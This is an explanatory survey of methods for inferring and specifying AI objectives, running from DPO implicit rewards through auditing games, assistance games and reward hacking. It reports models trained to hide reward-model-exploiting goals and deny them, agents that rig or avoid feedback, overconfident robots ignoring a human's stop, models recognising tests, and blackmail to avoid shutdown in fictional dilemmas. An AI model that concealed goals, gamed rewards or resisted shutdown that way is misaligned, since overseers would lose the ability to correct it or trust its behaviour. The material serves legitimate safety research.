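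E[r(x,y)] − β E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the cost of moving away from it. To find the best policy, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and define

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β E[log(π(y|x)/π∗(y|x))]

The policy doesn't affect the first term. The expectation in the second is never negative, and it is 0 only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

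r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to build a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It tunes the model on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. This works because people compare two answers to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels.

The formula is the one-step case of the general result about noisy agents, in which any function v could be used in place of the unknown values. Nothing follows the answer, so the value of the next state is 0. The penalty for drifting from the reference model acts like an entropy bonus with λ = β plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(y|x). Only one number for each prompt, V(x) = β log Z(x), remains unknown.

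Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and β is 0.5. The table shows two possible answers.

| Answer | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning | Ratio | β log(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Flattery | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The implicit reward of the honest answer is 0.90 higher, so by the usual choice formula, a judge with this reward would prefer it 71% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards would produce the same tuned model, so we can't tell whether both answers are very good or very bad according to the reward, or how either compares with an answer to a different prompt. This matters once a model can influence what its user asks next, because it may then have a reason to steer the user towards prompts that lead to higher rewards.

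The tuned model still flatters more often than it criticises. An observer who ignored the reference model and computed β log π(y|x) would conclude that flattery has the higher reward, by 0.26. The implicit reward measures what tuning changed, so any habit the model already had contributes 0 to it. To predict what the model will do, we need to know those habits as well as the implicit reward.

An implicit reward can be computed from any two models that give nonzero probabilities to the same answers, even if the second learned by copying text, without any reward. Being able to compute one is therefore no evidence that the network represents a reward. The calculation recovers the reward used in training only if training reached the best policy, and in practice training usually stops earlier.

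Dividing the answer into tokens adds ambiguity. The reward for each token is β log(π/π_ref) for that token, plus the value of the text before the token is added, minus the value of the text after. When we add up the rewards over the whole answer, the values in between cancel, as in potential shaping, so we can't tell from the policy which tokens earned the reward.

### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

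Joselowitz and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to compute the reward. They then tried to recover that reward as a weighted sum of the network's internal features, choosing weights that scored non-toxic sentences well above toxic ones. This method is similar to Ng and Russell's search for the reward with the widest margin.

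The recovered rewards classified human-labelled test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This was slightly better than the original reward's accuracy, so the method had not simply copied it. In a simpler experiment with sentences that each ended in one adjective, the recovered reward had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true ordering, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

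They also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On one benchmark, the original training had cut the smaller model's probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had only cut it from 23.7% to 22.2%, and training on the recovered reward did about as well.

The reward recovered from the larger model was more accurate, even though that model's behaviour had changed little. This is probably because the method learned from sentences already labelled toxic or non-toxic, so much of the information came from the labels rather than the model. For a model whose training is unknown, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know which property that is.

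When the original training had gone badly, the recovered reward for the smaller model was right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect faulty training, but a failure could also occur because the chosen features don't capture what the model responds to.

The method also produced many different rewards that worked about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for inferring a model's goals. If an empty reply scores 0, the first kind of reward gives a model little incentive to write anything else, while the second gives it an incentive to write a non-toxic reply.

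### Asking a model to choose between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different sums of money or numbers of lives saved. They gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and fitted these numbers to the model's choices using the formula

P(x chosen over y) = F([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

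where F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the averages are equal. They found that the choices of larger models were more coherent. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing, including ones that put different values on the lives of people from different countries.

Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied considerably with how the questions were presented. Averaging answers over both orders of the options corrects for a tendency to pick the first one, but not for the effects of wording or of being forced to choose.

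A forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a strong preference. Suppose a model would call lives in two countries equally valuable 90% of the time if it could, but picks country A 55% of the time when it has to choose. If the utility of each outcome has a spread of 1, the fitted gap in utility is about 0.18. Suppose the model also responds only weakly to the number of people saved, so that the fitted utility of saving N people is 0.1 × log N plus a constant for the country. Multiplying N by about six then raises utility by 0.18, so the model appears to value one life in country A as much as about six in country B.

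These choices could be perfectly consistent and still be weak evidence of how the model would act. A model could give coherent answers just from having learned which countries writers mention most sympathetically. Better evidence would come from tasks where the model allocates something without being asked about its values.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, instead used a narrow task that psychologists had already studied in people. Somebody has baked a cake, and a speaker who privately gives it between one and five stars has to comment on it. The model picks one of eight phrases, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The formula for its choice is

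P(phrase) ∝ exp(α[ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre])

U_inf is higher when the listener is more likely to work out the true rating. U_soc is the rating the listener will infer, on the assumption that people like hearing their cake is good. U_pre measures how well the speaker comes across as having a particular balance, φ, between informing and pleasing. The weights ω set how much each consideration matters, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best phrase.

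A simplified example without U_pre shows how choices reveal the weights. A speaker describes a one-star cake as either "terrible" or "not amazing". "Terrible" gives the listener an 80% chance of inferring one star and an average guess of 1.2 stars, while "not amazing" gives 30% and 2.2 stars. With α = 4 and weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, the speaker says "terrible" 82% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker says it 30% of the time. An observer who knows the other numbers can therefore infer the weights from how often the speaker says "terrible".

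Those other numbers include the speaker's beliefs about what the phrases mean. Murthy and colleagues measured these beliefs separately by asking each model whether a speaker who gave the cake a certain rating thought it was "terrible", then asking the same about the other phrases. This reduces the risk of mistaking an unusual understanding of a word for an unusual goal.

When models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reasoned before answering, the balance φ they projected, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure information), shifted towards information. A small amount of reasoning raised φ by about 0.23, and a larger amount had much the same effect. Instructions to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the models further than similar instructions shift people. When told to make the listener feel good, the models put a high weight on appearing kind but low weights on both information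 and the listener's actual enjoyment, the pattern Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy.

They also tracked two open models through preference training, using two sets of feedback and two training algorithms. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm, so the resulting balance could not have been predicted well from the preference data alone.

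The fitted weights predicted new choices with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are easy to beat, and beating them doesn't show that these three considerations are the right ones. A model that avoids harsh words because its developers penalised rudeness might appear to care about the listener's feelings. In some versions of the task, the model also had to predict what another speaker would say, which tests its understanding of people as much as its own priorities.

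### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether an investigation finds a model's goal by planting the goal themselves. In a 2025 "auditing game", Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models score highly and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

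*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers build such a model. They first train it on invented documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then train it to act on 47 of these biases and to deny doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. Finding a single habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, is not enough.

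Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models to test it on. Each model was taught one of 14 hidden behaviours in one of two ways, then trained not to confess in one of two ways. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and writing reward functions that are easy to cheat.

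The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table gives its average success rate with some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a second AI writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
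| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The second AI was needed because the agent seldom used the tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. Steering the models toward honesty was counterproductive because their outputs often described faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

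One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, since it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

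The way researchers had trained the model affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. No tool raised the latter rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model a real system with a hidden goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that goals planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than goals that emerge gradually.

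Most of the benchmark measures whether an auditor can identify a behaviour, which is easier than identifying the goal behind it. Even so, the agent sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this directly, but it diagnosed sycophancy.

### Turning activations into text

A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate them into words with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation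 in the activations.

This reward does not require descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they correspond to anything that influences behaviour. They used the odd-number test, with its hint that even answers earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is stronger evidence than the description alone, because it shows that the model's choice depended on what the description referred to.

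Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the method with an AI auditor investigating a model like the one in the original auditing game. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the underlying motive in 12–15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for examining activations. The NLA helped the auditor connect odd habits to their cause, which behaviour alone had not established. For example, one description called the chocolate in a recipe a known bias of reward models. The NLA didn't help the auditor find many more odd habits.

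The auditor still failed more than four times out of five, and the results depended on which layer of the network the researchers examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the motive behind the biases.

Internal evidence can also show when a model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour outside it. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and below 1% for ordinary conversations. All the methods that rely on a model's answers to researchers assume that it would behave the same way elsewhere, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

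The descriptions contain many errors, including invented quotations and names of people who don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody can check claims about the model's motives as directly.

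In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed another technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. It also uncovered reasoning that the model's output left out. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why such methods have become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their thinking, people who read only the output will catch fewer problems, so Lindsey's team now prioritizes detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

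### Combining methods that fail differently

| Method | What it assumes | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Tuning reached the best balance of reward and closeness to the reference | Habits from before tuning, or a wrong value of β |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The features include whatever the model responds to | Examples that researchers sorted by the answer they expected |
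| Fitted utilities | Stated choices match what the model would do | Wording, forced choices and learned stereotypes |
| Politeness model | Three considerations explain the choice of phrase | A consideration the formula leaves out |
| Auditing by conversation | Some prompt will bring out the behaviour | Rare triggers and training against confession |
| Activations turned into text | The descriptions reflect what drives the model | Invented details, or the wrong layer |

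Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they wouldn't both fail for the same reason. A survey and a conversation about a model's values can both mislead if the model has learned to give reassuring answers. Activations and training data are less likely to share an error. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to reply. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, searched for them, and found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not.

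## How should an objective be specified or learned?

A person who wants a robot to move a suitcase can state a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, or write a reward, as a table of scores for the robot to maximize. Researchers have usually assumed that people find goals easier to specify. Rani and colleagues tested this assumption on non-experts, most of whom had never taken an AI course.

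### Stating a goal or writing a reward

The study used three simulated tasks: carrying a suitcase through a workspace, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also needs charging. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. Fifteen people watched a video of each task and wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a list of facts and once as a table of scores for combinations of facts and actions. Another fifteen read an objective and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. Two smaller follow-ups repeated the writing task with changes.

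| What participants did | Goals wrong | Rewards wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an objective | 82% | 53% |
| Wrote one after a video that marked when facts stopped being true | 27% | 33% |
| Wrote one for the suitcase task, scoring facts without actions | 33% | 33% |
| Predicted behaviour from an objective | 7% | 9% |

When people specified goals, their usual mistake was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, someone who saw the robot pick up the suitcase and later put it down might list "the robot is holding the suitcase", which makes the goal impossible. A reward can include points for picking up the suitcase without contradiction. Once the videos marked when facts stopped being true, the difference between goals and rewards nearly disappeared.

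The researchers also graded goals and rewards differently. A goal had to match the correct list, while a reward only had to reproduce the video. About 9% of the rewards in the main study reproduced the video but also allowed other behaviour. Counting those as wrong would raise the error rate for rewards to 62%, still below the rate for goals.

Nevertheless, 87% of those who wrote objectives found goals easier than rewards, and writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward. But each action in these tasks had only one possible result and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so the study left out failures like that of the corridor agent, which paces back and forth to collect a bonus.

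Converting a goal into a reward can also produce the wrong behavior. Rani and colleagues suggest giving points for each goal fact that is true when the agent ends the task. Suppose the car gets 1 point for having delivered its passenger and 1 for having a full battery, with γ = 0.9. If it has delivered the passenger and charging would take seven more steps, charging before it stops is worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96. The car does better to stop at once with a flat battery and get 1 point. To prevent this, the designer needs a reward that gives points only when every goal fact is true.

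### Why the best reward may differ from the designer's objective

Even a designer who can write down exactly what they want may do better to reward something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, use a fitness function F to score an agent's whole life by the designer's standard, and a separate reward r to drive the agent's learning. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

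r∗ = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a particular agent as it learns from r in an environment drawn at random. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns as well as on what the designer wants.

Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. It could not eat while thirsty, and after drinking it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst although the fitness function ignored it. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more often, but left it too little time to eat. Rewarding a means to the goal can therefore help a slow learner,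 but only within a narrow range, beyond which the agent pursues the means for its own sake.

Water was equally useful in every life, so the designer could build its usefulness into the reward. The agent had to learn where food and water were through its value function, because their positions changed from one life to the next.

Limited foresight is another reason to change the reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. If the bird plans three steps ahead and the nearest worm is six steps away, every action appears to be worth 0, so it moves at random. The researchers added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps and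 0.9 after ten, so the bird explores systematically. The bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could always foresee a worm, and the designer's objective was itself the best reward.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but could not see a worm until it reached the worm's location. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. With the best reward, it ate about 75 per 1,000 steps, compared with 115 for an agent that could remember where it had already looked. That reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. Anyone who inferred the designer's goal from these weights would conclude that the designer wanted a bird that wanders. A more capable bird might well wander too, because repeating an action after ten steps gives it a reward of 0.89,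 about six times the reward for eating a worm.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers also write the wrong reward by accident. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that what a designer wants is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The designer chose the written reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but poor evidence of what she wants in others.

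The model is the usual formula for noisy choices, except that Alice now chooses a reward function instead of an action:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

A larger β means that Alice is better at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice tests her robot on a map with two routes to a target. One takes 3 steps and crosses two grass cells, and the other takes 5 steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of -1. She writes a reward that penalises grass, and the robot takes the dirt route. The map has no lava, so she doesn't think about it, and lava has a value of 0 in her reward.

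The robot considers two possibilities for grass, that each cell costs Alice an extra 2 or nothing. It considers three for a cell of unfamiliar terrain such as lava, that it is worth −10, 0 or 10. It starts by treating all the combinations as equally likely. If Alice minds grass, the grass route is worth −7 to her and the dirt route −5. If she doesn't, they are worth −3 and −5. With β = 1, and if her only alternative was a reward that ignores grass, she would write the penalty with probability

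exp(−5)/[exp(−5) + exp(−7)] = 0.88

if she minds grass, and 0.12 if she doesn't. The robot's probability that she minds grass therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88. But its three probabilities for lava stay at one third each, because on a map without lava, any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour.

The robot then moves to a new map, where it can reach the target in 3 steps by crossing one cell of lava or in 7 steps by going around the lava on dirt.

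| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Around | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that took Alice's reward literally would use the middle column and drive across. A robot that maximised the average over possible rewards would also drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as following the average reward, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead picks the plan with the best worst case, so it goes around.

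To compare worst cases, the robot has to measure every possible reward from a common reference point. Subtracting 30 from both routes in the column where lava is worth 10 doesn't change which route scores higher in that column, but it lowers the worst cases to −23 for going across and −37 for going around, so the robot would choose the lava. In the researchers' tests, the best reference point was the behaviour that the written reward had produced in training.

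In simulated grids, this method made robots much less likely to enter lava. It helped even when the robot had no lava detector, only a list of 50 numbers describing each cell. It worked less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The tests are weak evidence about human designers because the simulated designers made exactly the kinds of error the method assumes.

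Alice can also provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines such rewards using the same kind of inference. A second map with an equally clear choice about grass would raise the probability that Alice minds grass from 0.88 to 0.98. The robot would still have no evidence about lava unless one of the maps contained lava.

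A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar terrain is a pot of gold worth 10, going around leaves Alice 14 worse off than driving across. Asking her would be better, because a robot that knew the answer could take the better route in each case, for an average of (−7 − 3 + 7)/3 = −1. That is 2 more than it gets by driving across without asking, so even a robot that only maximises the average should ask if doing so leaves Alice less than 2 worse off.

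### Staying unsure of what the person wants

An assistance game makes this kind of learning part of the robot's task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each possible value. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it, so neither learning nor teaching needs a separate reward.

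Suppose the robot can announce that it plans to cross the lava, then wait before crossing so that Alice can stop it and send it around. Compared with going around, crossing is worth −6, 4 or 14, which averages 4. If Alice stops the robot only when crossing would be harmful, waiting is worth 0, 4 or 14, which averages 6, so the robot does better by leaving her able to stop it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as the lesson of the off-switch game, in which the robot treats a person's decision to shut it down as evidence about what the person wants.

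The argument fails if Alice errs too often or the robot is too confident. If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 8e, and the robot does better by ignoring her when e exceeds 0.25. If the robot is certain that the lava is harmless, crossing is worth 4 and waiting is worth 4(1 − e), so any chance of a mistake gives it a reason to ignore her. An overconfident robot has the same reason to ignore her, even if it is wrong about the lava.

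The robot must also know how the person chooses their actions. Suppose somebody wants either a red cup or a blue one and walks through the left-hand door. If they would use that door for either cup because it is nearer, the robot learns nothing about which one they want. But if they know the robot is watching and use the right-hand door whenever they want blue, the robot can infer from the same walk that they want red. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence on the person's whole strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) evaluates the person and the robot jointly over repeated rounds, since even the best assistant can do little with actions that reveal nothing about the person's goal.

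Researchers have solved fairly large games of this kind. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites AssistanceZero, a method that produced a helpful assistant in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot can be unsure which utility function a person has while still assuming that they have one. If some of the person's values are incomparable, no utility function describes that person's values, and a robot that keeps asking may become confident in a ranking that its own questions created. The objection is serious for broad questions about how to live but weaker for questions about lava, because people usually have a preference there.

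When a robot helps several people, it must also combine what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people may then mislead the robot to get their own way. It studies a case where people first choose among options for themselves, and the robot then chooses to maximise everyone's total reward. This reduces the incentive to mislead, because anyone who pretends to prefer an option has to take it.

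### When an agent can influence what it learns

In the original assistance game, θ is fixed, so the robot can discover what the person wants but cannot change it. Real feedback is easier to influence, so an agent that is learning its reward while trying to maximise it may steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker's reward, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its reward by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother loses 1 point under both rewards, the child asks her, because it then scores 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would score by asking the father. Yet the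 child would have scored 1 point more under either reward by asking the father and becoming a banker anyway.

Influence is harmless if the agent's actions can only reveal the right reward and never determine it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the probability of a reward R after a history h must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over possible environments. The history may change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, but the environment alone fixes which reward is right. This holds for the child if the parents always agree, since asking either one reveals the same fact.

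A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires that no policy changes the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions the agent might learn. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it cannot favour banking. When learning is unriggable, the agent will never accept a loss that is certain under every possible reward, but it can still distort the learning. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

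Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases in a small grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. They defined the correct career as whatever the mother would say. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1.

| What the parents would say | What the influenceable agent did | Its correct return | Return of an uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, though it already knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
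| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent knew that either parent would say "doctor". But as long as it didn't ask, its rules gave the banker's reward a probability of one half, so it expected 4.9 from the money. An agent that treats feedback as the source of its objective can therefore have a reason to avoid feedback.

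One remedy is to define the reward by what people would have said without the agent's interference. An agent told to follow the instructions that somebody will put in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write them itself. It loses that reason if it is told to follow the instructions the person would have written if nobody had switched it on, because a forged note is no evidence of what those would have been. Any learning process can be changed in this way, but the agent has to estimate what people would have done, and the designer has to settle the rules in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem because people will want to correct mistakes they did not foresee.

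### When can an agent not game a proxy?

A learned reward will usually differ from the true one, so designers need to know when the difference is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, raising the expected return under the learned reward cannot lower it under the true reward.

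Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, meaning that switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it scores cleaning the attic, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because it then scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

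These examples assume that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If it can clean a room with some probability instead, even the safe proxies fail. For example, with the proxy that omits the kitchen, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

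Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so if the proxy rates two policies as equal and the true reward doesn't, a small change to the better policy can make it slightly worse on the proxy while leaving it better on the true reward. It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because small changes are still possible.

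In a fixed environment, a useful proxy that is unhackable, meaning that nobody could game it, must be the true reward changed only by potential shaping, positive scaling or redistribution. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that ranks those policies differently from the true reward.

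They also call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, even if training is unlikely to move from one policy to the other. A robot that already cleans the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time can raise its proxy score by cleaning the attic more often, while still cleaning the kitchen every time. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice, even though it lacks the guarantee of safety that an unhackable one provides.

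*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of hacking, based on an existing policy such as typical human driving. A proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the existing policy does. Suppose the existing policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, for an average true reward of 1.5. An agent that optimises a proxy counting the attic and bedroom gets at least 2, so it isn't hacking. If the proxy counts only the attic, an optimal agent may clean nothing else and get 1, which is hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense. This guarantees at least as much true reward as the starting policy earns, which is useful only if the starting policy is acceptable.

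Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it. The check has to cover situations unlike those in training, since a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

### Rewarding behaviour or teaching reasons

Developers can also explain to a language model why some behaviour is better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In most experiments, they trained the models to imitate written examples, and they report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

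The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of training.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
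| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Both 30-million-token sets showed an AI behaving well, but the examples with reasoning worked much better. Choosing examples by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used in training worked less well than keeping those in which the AI behaved well. The researchers think this reward model's scores were a poor guide to how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

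Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour there but not in separate automated audits, so the tests became less useful for finding the problems that remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The advice examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, were much less like the tests but led to the best overall result in an audit.

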